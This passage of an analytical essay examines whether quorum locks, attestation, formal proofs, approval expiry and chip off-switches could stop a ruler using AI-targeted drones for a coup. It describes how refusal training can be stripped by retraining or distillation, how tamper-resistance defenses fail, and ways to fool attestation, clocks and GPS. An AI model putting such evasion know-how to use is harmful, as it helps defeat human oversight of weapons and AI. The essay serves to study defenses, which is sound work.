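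Inspectors also need to watch how the chips get their keys. If the factory writes a private key into each chip, it can keep a copy. It is safer for each chip to generate its private key internally and reveal only the matching public key. For treaties, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list of these public keys, so anyone can check that the lists agree.

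With such a list, the keyholders could encrypt the unlocking message so that only the chips on it can read the message. A chip the ruler made later, without inspectors present, would never receive the model, however closely it resembled the others. The ruler could still build new drones with new chips but would need another model to put in them. This may be the most valuable thing inspection can add, because it gives the keyholders some influence over the next batch as well as the present one.

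A list of approved chips works only if inspectors checked the original batch and the ruler cannot force the keyholders to add new chips. Legitimate growth of the arsenal would create pressure to add them. If the state needs 5,000 more drones in a war and the inspectors want three months to examine the chips, the keyholders must choose between delaying the drones and trusting chips that nobody has checked.

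Petrie and colleagues accept that their design can't bind a chip-making state forever, since the state could "gradually exit the agreement" by producing chips without the mechanism. That may be tolerable for the treaties they have in mind, because the largest AI data centers contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and other states would have time to notice and respond while a rival replaced them. But a ruler planning a coup might need only 500 chips, and they would only have to be good enough to fly a drone and recognize a person.

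## Whether a weapon can prove what it is running and check its authorization when cut off

Before the keyholders unlock 200 drones for an exercise, they need to know what software the drones are running. If the ruler's technicians have installed firmware that never erases the targeting model, one approval gives the ruler 200 permanently unlocked weapons. The keyholders can't open every drone before each approval, so they have to rely on attestation, a device's signed statement of its hardware and software. Once in the air, the drones have to check that the keyholders still approve, possibly without radio contact.

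### How a drone reports its software

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a general description of attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. It is about networked computers, but the steps would be much the same in a drone:

1. When someone switches the drone on, permanent code in its chip calculates the fingerprint of the next program, stores it where that program cannot change it, and then starts the program.
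2. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the approval software and the encrypted targeting model.
3. The keyholders' computer, called the verifier, sends the drone a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs this number together with all the fingerprints, using a private key that should exist nowhere else.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

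A modified program can falsify later measurements, but the program that ran before it has already recorded the modified program's fingerprint. The random number stops technicians from reusing an old report. Without it, they could record a good report on Monday, install new firmware on Tuesday, and send Monday's report whenever the verifier asked.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a commercial use that closely resembles the quorum lock. A manufacturer sells devices that contain an encrypted machine-learning model and releases the key only to devices that pass attestation, so even the customer who owns the device cannot read the model. With drones, the keyholders would take the manufacturer's place and the state would be the customer.

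### What a correct report leaves open

A correct report proves only that something holding the drone's private key signed the approved fingerprints. If the ruler's factory issued the keys, it could put one in an ordinary laptop, which would sign whatever the ruler wanted. Anyone who stole a key from a genuine chip, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could do the same. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the equipment that loads secret keys into devices needs protected keys of its own, which somebody had to load earlier. Chips that generate their own keys avoid most of this problem, but the keyholders' inspectors would still have to make sure that each public key they record came from the chip in front of them.

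The list of approved software is just as sensitive. Anyone who can edit it can add firmware that ignores the quorum, and every drone running that firmware will pass verification. The ruler has to corrupt only one verifier if the defense ministry maintains it for all five keyholders, but three if each keyholder runs a separate verifier with its own copy of the list.

A drone also has several processors, and the report may not cover all of them. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large network router in which one main module collects signed reports from the others. In a drone, the AI chip could collect them from the flight controller and the unit that arms the warhead. If the designers left the arming unit out of the report, a technician could wire a switch to it without changing any software the chip measures.

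Even a complete report shows only what a drone was running when the report was made. A drone could pass at nine o'clock and receive new firmware at ten. Designers can reduce this risk by making the chip erase the readable model whenever it restarts, so that new firmware starts without one. But if a flaw in the approval software lets someone alter it while it is running, the fingerprints taken at start-up will remain correct and won't reveal the change.

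Attestation also can't reveal weapons that the keyholders never registered. If a secret factory has made 500 extra drones, the verifier still receives correct reports from all 10,000 registered ones. A ruler could also divert registered drones. Suppose that on a typical day 300 of the 10,000 don't answer because they are broken, in transit or out of range. If technicians took away another 50 to convert them, the number would rise to 350, which could look like normal variation. The keyholders could require the armed forces to show an inspector any drone that has been silent for a month. That would work in peacetime, but in a war that destroys 2,000 drones a month, a ruler could report a few hundred as lost and keep them.

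### What machine-checked proofs could add

Attestation identifies the firmware but doesn't show that the firmware enforces the quorum correctly. Testing can't prove this either, because even a 1,000-byte approval message has too many possible values to try them all. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range.

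Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic did this work with a partner, Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it took a few weeks. Claude proved that, for each of 239 entry points, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

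A guarantee like this would be valuable in a drone because the approval software has to read messages from outside, and a memory error in that code could let an attacker take over the drone without any keys. Ruling out such errors would also remove one way to alter the software while it is running.

The keyholders would not need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Claude wrote the proofs in Anthropic's project, and the core of a separate program, Rocq, checked them. A judge's experts could run the same kind of checker on their own computers. They would not need to trust the ruler's compiler either, because the proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes. Attestation would then show that the file in the drone is the proven one. If a proof takes weeks instead of years, the office that signs the firmware could demand a new one with every major update.

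But a program that never crashes can still fire without approval. The keyholders need proof of a stronger property, such as a guarantee that the firing signal turns on only if three different keyholders have signed an order covering this drone, this place and this time. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes specifying what to prove and modeling the system correctly. They wrote this for a verification company, which has an interest in stressing the part that still needs experts, but the point is sound. If the engineers specified "three valid signatures" without the word "different", a drone that accepted the judge's signature three times would still meet the specification.

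A proof also depends on its model of the machine. Claude's proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a modeled processor and operating system. A drone's software may do many things at once, and someone in a laboratory can make a real chip skip an instruction. The software beneath a verified program can also be faulty. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that bombarding a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with automatically generated inputs exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language the program relied on.

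Proofs would mainly protect the drones from hackers and rogue officers who exploit mistakes in the code. They would do little against a ruler who can replace the code, because a proof about one file doesn't apply to its replacement. They also don't cover the targeting model's judgment, since nobody can write an exact definition of a military vehicle in terms of pixels.

### What jamming has done to drones in Ukraine

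In Ukraine, drones often lose their radio link during an attack, and small attack drones are especially likely to lose it just before impact, when they drop behind trees or buildings that block the signal and come close to the jammers protecting the target. Manufacturers on both sides have therefore automated the last stage of flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software steers the drone into it even if the link fails. Some units avoid jamming by flying drones that trail an optical fiber, but the fiber's length limits their range.

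This kind of automation starts after a person has chosen the target, so it is compatible with a quorum that approves the operation beforehand, but it is hard to combine with one that must approve at the moment of impact. But in the drone that hit the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, the software reportedly chose the target.

The war has favored weapons that keep attacking when the link fails, and officers who have learned this will object to a lock that disarms drones when they lose contact. Their objection deserves to be taken seriously, but the experience behind it comes mainly from single drones that lose contact for seconds or minutes. It is weaker evidence of how often a whole force would lose contact with its keyholders for hours.

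The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons lists "communications degradation" as a possible cause of failure, along with human error and malfunctions (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

### Approving each strike or approving in advance

Live approval by a quorum makes more sense for rare decisions, such as allowing any attack inside a city, than for individual strikes. Approving every strike over a live link would give the quorum the most control in theory. But if each of the 10,000 drones attacked once a day, three approvals per strike would require 30,000 decisions, or 6,000 for each of the five keyholders. In a 16-hour working day, each keyholder would have to make a decision about every ten seconds. Even without jamming, they would soon be approving strikes without looking at them.

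The alternative is to load a signed order before launch, with limits on time, place and target that the drone can check without a link. American B-1 bombers on nuclear alert combined the two methods. Their PALs were unlocked before takeoff, but the crew could not use the weapons until an authorization code arrived. Drones could likewise decrypt the targeting model on the ground and wait for a short signal in the air. A signed approval is only a few kilobytes and a transmitter can repeat it for minutes, so it is much harder to jam than live video.

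Designers must also decide what a drone does when it has neither a link nor a valid approval. Oktenli argued in his Modern War Institute article that any action a system completes before a human can intervene is, in practice, taken without authority. His design blocks only high-stakes actions, so a system without approval could still reposition itself or collect sensor data. A commander would therefore lose less by disarming a drone, since it could still watch the enemy or fly home.

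| Rule | If an enemy jams the link | If the ruler cuts off the keyholders |
|---|---|---|
| Live approval for every strike | The drones stop attacking | The drones stop attacking |
| Advance approval with limits | They can attack within the limits until it expires | They can attack within the limits until it expires |
| Keep attacking without approval | They can attack indefinitely | They can attack indefinitely |

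The two columns are identical because a drone can't tell who cut the link, or whether the keyholders have stopped approving attacks. If the drones keep attacking without approval, a ruler can bypass the keyholders just by switching off a transmitter.

### How long an approval should last

Suppose the keyholders renew every drone's approval continuously, so each drone has a nearly new approval when it loses contact. If approvals last 24 hours and the quorum withdraws its consent at noon, the ruler has 10,000 armed drones until noon the next day, which may be long enough to arrest a legislature. If approvals last 30 minutes, the ruler has only until 12:30, but a two-hour outage in a war would disarm the whole force for an hour and a half.

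| Length of approval | Ruler's armed time after consent ends | Disarmed during a 2-hour outage | Disarmed during a 12-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | None | 10 hours |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | None | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | None | None |

This trade-off exists however long an approval lasts. An approval that lasts through a six-hour outage also gives a ruler at least six hours to use the weapon without a new approval. The keyholders could broadcast a cancellation, but a ruler who controls the transmitters would block it.

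Geography can ease the trade-off. Suppose the drones can fly 30 kilometers and their base is 300 kilometers from the capital. Trucks averaging 60 kilometers an hour would need four and a half hours to bring them within range of it. A three-hour approval would outlast a two-hour outage at the front but expire before the drones could reach the capital. Drones based near the capital could have 30-minute approvals, or none in peacetime.

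This doesn't protect a city near the front. It also fails if the ruler moves the drones by air, or moved them closer while the keyholders were still renewing their approvals. Drones with a range of 1,000 kilometers would need limits on where they can operate as well as when.

### Whose clock and whose map

An approval that expires at noon can still be used afterward if the ruler's technicians can set the drone's clock back to eleven. Birkholz and colleagues warn that many secure enclaves have no clock of their own and cannot rely on an outside one. Instead of using clocks, a system can broadcast a new marker at regular intervals so that devices can check how recent a message is. But an attacker who can tamper with the markers may be able to keep every device in the same interval forever, "effectively freezing time".

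A drone can enforce a time limit without knowing the date. It sends the keyholders a random number, starts a timer, and accepts their signed reply for 30 minutes from that moment. Delaying the reply only uses up the 30 minutes. If the drone also discards its approval whenever it loses power, nobody can prolong the approval by switching the drone off.

The timer and the crystal that drives it have to be inside the sealed enclosure, because otherwise technicians could swap in a slower one. An ordinary quartz crystal gains or loses about two seconds a day, which is accurate enough. O'Gara and colleagues list clocks, counters that only count up, and a secure power source among the components that hardware controls on AI chips might need.

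Position is harder to verify because the information has to come from outside. Technicians can use a small transmitter beside the drone to imitate the satellite signals it would receive at the border. In the United States, the president also commands the armed forces that operate GPS, the usual source of those signals. Signed satellite signals would help, but an attacker can record and rebroadcast them. Motion sensors inside the enclosure, or a camera that compares the ground with a stored map, would make deception harder.

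Nuclear missile warheads have sensors that allow them to arm only after strong acceleration, free fall and deceleration, so someone who steals a warhead without its missile cannot easily detonate it. This works because a missile's flight is distinctive, but a motion sensor would have difficulty distinguishing a drone attack on the capital from one at the border.

The keyholders could check the drones' location themselves before takeoff. O'Gara and colleagues discuss location checks for exported AI chips, which could reveal that a chip has reached a prohibited country. One way to check is to time a drone's signed reply to a radio signal. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the drone is at most 150 kilometers away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Delays can make the drone seem farther away but never nearer. The keyholders must control the transmitters,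 and a stolen key would let another device answer from the right place. The check also requires a working link, so it can't replace a position sensor during jamming.

A drone can enforce a limit on targets without knowing the time or its location. If the approval covers only armored vehicles, the ruler can't use the drones against a crowd without deceiving the targeting model. The ruler's engineers could insert a computer that replaced each person in the camera image with a tank, but that computer would first have to find the people, and a ruler with software that could do this would already have much of what an unlocked drone needs. This makes target limits more robust than place limits, provided the model can reliably tell targets apart. They would be less useful against a ruler who wanted to destroy the tanks of army units that remained loyal to the constitution.

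### How the US Navy handled poor communications

American missile submarines faced lost contact long before drones did. The Navy did not put PALs on their missiles, partly because communication with submarines is unreliable and the missiles would be useless if the unlocking code failed to arrive. It relied instead on a launch procedure that involved the ship's loudspeakers, several keys and most of the crew.

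Bombers and land-based strategic missiles had coded controls by about 1977, after officials had begun to worry more about insiders. Submarines got a coded system later, apparently similar to the one on bombers. If it works the same way, a crew that receives no code cannot fire. This suggests that even a force with very poor communications may eventually accept a lock that blocks firing by default.

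The Navy had other reasons to do without PALs, since an enemy was unlikely to capture a submarine and no foreign troops had custody of the weapons aboard. This makes the delay weaker evidence that poor communications make locks impractical. Like PALs, the later controls restrained the crew, not the president.

The older procedure worked without a link because the people who had to cooperate were on board. Drones have no crew, but the state could instead station three deputy keyholders at each launch base and connect them to the drones by a cable that nobody can jam from a distance. All three would have to approve before their base's drones could attack.

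This would solve much of the jamming problem, but it would give the ruler more people to pressure. Suppose there are 20 bases, each with 500 drones and three deputies, and each deputy has an independent 30 percent chance of giving in. The chance that all three give in is only 2.7 percent at any particular base but about 42 percent at one or more of the 20, compared with 16 percent for the single central quorum of three out of five. A single base would unlock only 500 drones, while the central quorum would unlock all 10,000, but 500 might be enough for the ruler's purposes.

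## Whether retraining, distillation and open-weight models make the lock irrelevant

Deputies at every launch base can refuse to unlock the targeting model, but this stops a ruler only if the drones have no other model to run. The omission argument applies to models as well as to weapons. Engineers can get a model that works without approval by retraining the approved one, distilling it (training a new model on its outputs), adapting an open-weight model that anyone can download, or training a new one from scratch.

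### What each route takes

Retraining means continuing a model's training with new examples until it behaves differently. A ruler would need to retrain the approved model if its developers had taught it not to fire without permission, or to recognize only armored vehicles. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. But engineers have to be able to read the weights first, so encrypting them prevents retraining until a readable copy leaks.

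Distillation requires a running model and many images, but not access to the weights. Engineers record what the approved model recognizes in each image and train a second model to produce the same outputs. A drone that processes 30 images a second would label a million in a little over nine hours, so one approved exercise might be enough. The armed forces also have an innocent reason to save the video and model outputs from every flight, because engineers use both to find mistakes. After a few years, those recordings would be a good training set for a copy.

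The lock can limit when the approved model runs, and the keyholders could insist that drones encrypt their recordings, though encryption would make errors harder to fix. It is less certain that a large model could be distilled. Casper and colleagues discuss systems in which the developer keeps part of a model on its own computers, and report that nobody understands well how the cost of copying that part grows with the model's size.

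To adapt an open-weight model, the ruler needs a download, some chips and examples of military targets. Encrypting the approved model does not prevent this. The open model's developer cannot withdraw it either, as Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

The cost of training a new model depends mostly on its size. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained language models with about a billion weights from scratch on five Nvidia A100 chips, which date from 2020. By the usual estimate of six calculations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, such a run takes two to three days at 40 percent of the chips' rated speed. A targeting model learns from labeled images, and labeling them may well cost more than the computing.

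Training a model that rivals the best in the world is far more expensive. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion to build, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

| Route | What the ruler needs | Rough cost and time | What a lock on the approved weights can do |
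|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the approved model | A readable copy and new examples | Minutes to days; may cost under $100 | Block it until a copy leaks |
| Distill it | An unlocked model and many images | Days to weeks for a small model; unclear for a large one | Limit how often the model runs |
| Adapt an open-weight model | A download, chips and military data | Weeks to months, mostly for testing | Nothing |
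| Train a new model | Engineers, data and chips | Days of computing for a small model; billions of dollars for a leading one | Nothing |

Casper and colleagues think tying a model to particular secure chips could help only in niche applications. A state's drone force may be such a niche, because one buyer specifies all the hardware. That makes the lock on the approved model more practical, but it doesn't restrict other models.

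### Why a learned refusal is not an enforcing check

A developer could train the targeting model to refuse to attack without three approvals, but removing that check would not disable the weapon. Although the refusal behavior and the ability to find a tank are both in the weights, further training can weaken the refusal without much effect on the ability.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research on why a model's habits are so easy to change. That research found that fine-tuning, the additional training developers give a finished model, rarely alters the model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible by anyone who has the weights.

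The order of events also favors whoever holds the model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender acts once, before releasing the weights, while the attacker makes every later change and decides how long to keep training. A ruler who holds the drones' model would have the same advantage over its developers and could use it throughout a term of office.

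A learned refusal is still worth having against a rogue officer who can give orders but can't load new weights. It might also block an illegal order that people had missed. But the keyholders should not count it as part of the lock.

### Attempts to make weights resist retraining

Researchers have tried to make such safeguards last. TAR, a 2024 method, simulated retraining attacks during development and trained the model to withstand them. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use it because other teams had found that it held up poorly against real attacks and damaged the model's unrelated abilities. Developers of similar defenses often reported that they resisted retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best of these defenses lasted only several hundred retraining steps when outside teams tested them.

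Newer defenses have the same problem. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses and tested six of them on four open-weight models. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after continued retraining than at release. One defense kept harmfulness low on one of the four models, though, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability.

Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion used to train each model, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is not much.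 They suspect that an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good data. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the training data and also interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their largest model then needed 20 times as much retraining as it did after filtering alone. The smallest needed three times as much, so the method may work better on larger models. But the largest model, which has a billion weights, still needed only about 2.1 million tokens of retraining, roughly the text of 16 long books.

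Researchers disagree about how much filtering helps. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that an unfiltered model can, with little effort, be made to appear just as resistant to tampering by rewriting its weights in a different mathematical form. It concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), published the same month, still ranks strict filtering as the most durable safeguard so far, but says that protecting open-weight models remains an unsolved problem.

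The dispute matters less for drones than it might seem, because waiting for a quorum is a general tendency, like refusing harmful requests, and even filtering's supporters don't claim that it can instill one. Both O'Brien and colleagues and Casper and colleagues find that filtering works for detailed technical knowledge but poorly for general tendencies.

Developers could instead try filtering by target, leaving people out of the training images so that the model can find tanks but not protesters. None of these experiments tested an image-recognition model, but a ruler wouldn't face the shortage of data that might hinder someone seeking biological weapons, because pictures of people are free and plentiful. The filtering would also leave a drone unable to recognize and avoid civilians standing next to a tank.

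Filtering military knowledge out of a model that plans operations could also fail, because a ruler's staff could give the model the army's field manuals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned, but that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied while it is running.

### How capable a model a weapon needs

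Finding a vehicle in a video and steering toward it does not take a very capable model. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 with convolutional neural networks, an older kind of image-recognition model, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. The Russian drone that hit the gas station in Zaporizhzhia carried a small commercial computer. Many freely available object-detection models have fewer than 100 million weights, so two billion for the example's targeting model is a high estimate. A state with a few engineers and a collection of military images could probably replace such a model in months.

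Directing the whole force is much harder. Officers now decide which of the 10,000 drones go where, keep them supplied, interpret confused reports and change the plan when it fails. To replace them, a ruler might need one of the best existing models, and perhaps a better one than anybody has yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Planning a military operation presumably leaves less room for error than research at a small organization.

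A lock on the best model's weights therefore restricts command more than it restricts individual drones. It is also easier to enforce on the large models used for command. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion weights, 1,400 times as many as the example's targeting model. A closed model of similar size would run in a few guarded data centers, where the keyholders could post inspectors, and would be too large to fit on an ordinary memory stick.

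If the quorum locked only the command model, the ruler's drones could find targets, but the ruler would still need officers to plan their missions, and those officers could refuse. This would preserve part of the human veto that automation threatens to remove. The lock would help least against a small, quick coup. Surrounding a parliament with 500 drones takes a map, some simple software and perhaps a few dozen loyal people, but no advanced model. Holding a country of millions for a year would be far harder without either officers or a machine that could replace them.

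### How far open-weight models trail

A lock on the best closed model delays a ruler only until an open-weight model can do the same job. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the kind of test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's own estimates. In mid-2026, AISI measured the lag in hacking skills by comparing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with published questions and some with private ones.

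| What the tests measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI, September 2026) | About 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
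| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months, which covers all of these figures. The larger ones are probably the better guide for command, because models may have seen public test questions during training, which would inflate their scores, and because directing a force resembles a long cyberattack more than a single task. AISI cautions that its results on long attacks come from fewer tests.

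A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The American government's testing center, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That April, two closed models had made some of the biggest jumps AISI had ever seen. But the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the programming and other extended work that customers pay Anthropic for.

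Suppose that the first model able to replace a general staff appears in January 2028, and that a quorum locks it from the start. If open-weight models stay 3 to 12 months behind, an equivalent will arrive between April 2028 and January 2029. The lock will then have covered 6 to 25 percent of a ruler's four-year term. This delay happens only once, because after that anyone can download a good enough model.

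Delay also helps less here than when engineers have to break into drones. A ruler may get caught during six months of work to remove a check, but waiting that long for somebody else to publish a model leaves nothing for an inspector to find. The delay would last longer if developers stopped releasing their best weights, but the keyholders in one country can't make that decision for companies in another.

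### Open-weight models in military use

The best-documented examples come from China. The Belfer Center's study group reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations automatically. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama into a tool for intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

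Both examples involve analysis and planning, so they show that armed forces will adapt open models for staff work, but not that the models can command anything. A Chinese ruler may also have little need for open models. The Belfer Center notes that Chinese law compels domestic companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, so the government could ask a developer for a closed model.

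The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia does not show whether Russian engineers started from an open model. The American, Israeli and Ukrainian systems that the Belfer Center describes, such as Maven and Palantir's MetaConstellation, are specialized or commercial products and provide little evidence about open models.

Open models may matter most to smaller states. The Belfer Center expects these states to license commercial AI models because it considers building national ones prohibitively expensive for them. A supplier can attach conditions to a license, including a quorum, but a government can avoid them by downloading an open model of similar quality.

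### What falling costs change

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year once a level of ability is two years old. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a lower overall rate, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year.

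If a command model cost $10 million a year to run, a 13-fold annual fall in price would cut that to about $770,000 after one year and $59,000 after two. A 5-fold annual fall would cut it to $400,000 after two years. These are prices for using models, which fall partly because companies compete for customers, so a ruler running a model on the state's own chips might save less. They also don't directly measure the cost of training.

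Cheaper AI changes little for the head of a large state, who could already have afforded $10 million, but it changes more for people with smaller budgets, such as a general with one base or a governor with a private force. A plot that needed a national budget in one year might need only a departmental one two years later. Capable models are also getting smaller. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A truck at a drone base could carry several such cards.

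### Whether data and testing are harder to replace than weights

Supporters of the lock can reply that weights are only part of a working weapon. A downloaded model has not been trained on footage from the army's cameras, on its enemy's camouflage or to work with its orchestration software. Engineers have to adapt it with recordings from real battles, connect it to the rest of the system and test it until commanders trust it. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, which partly supports this argument.

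This reply is strong if an outsider is seeking the substitute. A militia with an open-weight model has no archive of battlefield video and no test range. But a ruler's armed forces have both, as well as the engineers who connected the approved model to the drones.

How much testing the substitute needs depends on what the ruler wants it for. If a model completes n independent test flights without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

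| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed without a failure | Time at 20 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 60 | 3 days |
| 1% or more | 300 | 15 days |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 150 days |

An army preparing for war might reasonably insist on 3,000 test flights, but a ruler preparing a coup could settle for 60. With a 5 percent failure rate, about 25 of 500 drones would crash or attack the wrong people, which might turn soldiers and the public against the ruler but probably wouldn't save the parliament. So the need to test the drones themselves is a weak obstacle.

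The need for testing is a stronger obstacle for a command model. One bad plan can misdirect thousands of drones at once, and nobody can rehearse the takeover of a country 60 times. The ruler could test the model in simulations, but would learn how it handled real units only from large exercises, which many officers would see. Without those exercises, the ruler would have to rely on a model that had never commanded real units, and might decide to keep the officers instead.

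Battlefield data would help the keyholders more if the ruler didn't already own it. The public trust that holds the weights could also hold the battlefield recordings and release them to engineers only for work on the approved model. This would slow distillation and the adaptation of an open-weight model. But in a war the enemy constantly changes its tactics and camouflage, so the engineers would need new recordings every week, and each release would give someone another chance to keep a copy.

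## Whether chip supply can enforce the check

A ruler with a good substitute model still needs processors to run it on. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing, but very few companies can make advanced chips, and no head of state controls every stage of their production. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in the United States, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and those factories use lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

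Supporters of chip controls hope to answer the omission argument by using this concentration to get the authorization check built into every chip good enough for a drone. Their plan depends on who controls the factories, whether drones need advanced chips, and whether the ruler already has unlocked ones.

### A chip that stops without a license

The most detailed design for such a chip comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would sit all over the chip, each controlling something the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. They work as follows:

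1. When the chip starts, every block has a usage allowance of zero and keeps its part of the chip switched off.
2. Each block generates a random number, and the chip sends these numbers to whoever holds the licensing key.
3. If the holder approves, he or she signs each number and returns the signatures, which are the licenses.
4. Each block checks its license against a public key built permanently into its circuitry, and increases its allowance.
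5. Every operation uses up part of the allowance. When it reaches zero, that part of the chip stops.

The chip stops running if its license isn't renewed. This works even if its owner has disconnected it from the internet, where a shutdown signal couldn't reach it.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Having many blocks makes an attack much harder. If a chip has 1,000 blocks and fails when even one stays active, an attacker who could defeat each block 99 percent of the time would have about a 0.004 percent chance of defeating them all. But a flaw shared by all the blocks could let an attacker defeat them together, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

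The main design stores no secret on the chip, so engineers have none to extract. It also suits a quorum, in which several independent parties would have to cooperate to use the licensing key, as Petrie suggests they should.

The design would need some changes to work in drones. The allowance counts operations, not hours, so a chip left on but idle would apparently keep its unused allowance. If the quorum granted each drone ten hours of use for an exercise and the crews used six, a ruler could keep the drones powered on and have four hours left months later. Preventing this would require adding a timer to the blocks. Restarting the chip also resets the allowance to zero, so a drone whose battery died at the front would need a new license before it could fly again.

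Petrie considers two kinds of attacker. The main one is a well-funded private group, such as a secret $1 billion project, that wants to unlock chips without being noticed. The second, which is harder to defend against, is a state that has the chips and attacks them openly, perhaps after helping to design or make them. A ruler with a chip industry is the second kind. The paper leaves open who should issue licenses, mentioning domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement. Using the design against the regulators' own head of state would go beyond what the paper proposes.

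The security goal is also too modest for this purpose. The design is meant to prevent unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips. That makes sense for data centers, but a ruler who needs 500 drones could succeed with 500 chips.

Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that widespread use would take another four years. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated long enough for this to work. Petrie has also proposed a firmware version that existing chips could use sooner, but it would be easier to attack physically.

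### Chips for training and chips for weapons

Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of large chips, so a supplier could probably stop a ruler from training one by withholding the chips or ceasing to renew their licenses. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per weight. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them could hold the model, though a working system would need somewhat more. A ruler who wanted a downloaded model to plan operations would therefore have to smuggle in only dozens of chips.

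The processors inside weapons are easier still to obtain. A drone's computer must be light and use little power, and it only has to be fast enough to recognize objects in video. Many companies make such processors, and a recent smartphone contains one that can run a small object-detection model. A state could take thousands of them out of phones if it had to. The argument from concentration is strong for training chips, weaker for the chips that run a command model, and very weak for the chips that fly a drone.

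### What investigators found in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, is the best-documented example of a cheap commercial processor in an autonomous weapon. The original account is Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (New York Times, 2026). The drone's most likely targets were the station's propane tanks, but it hit a wall.

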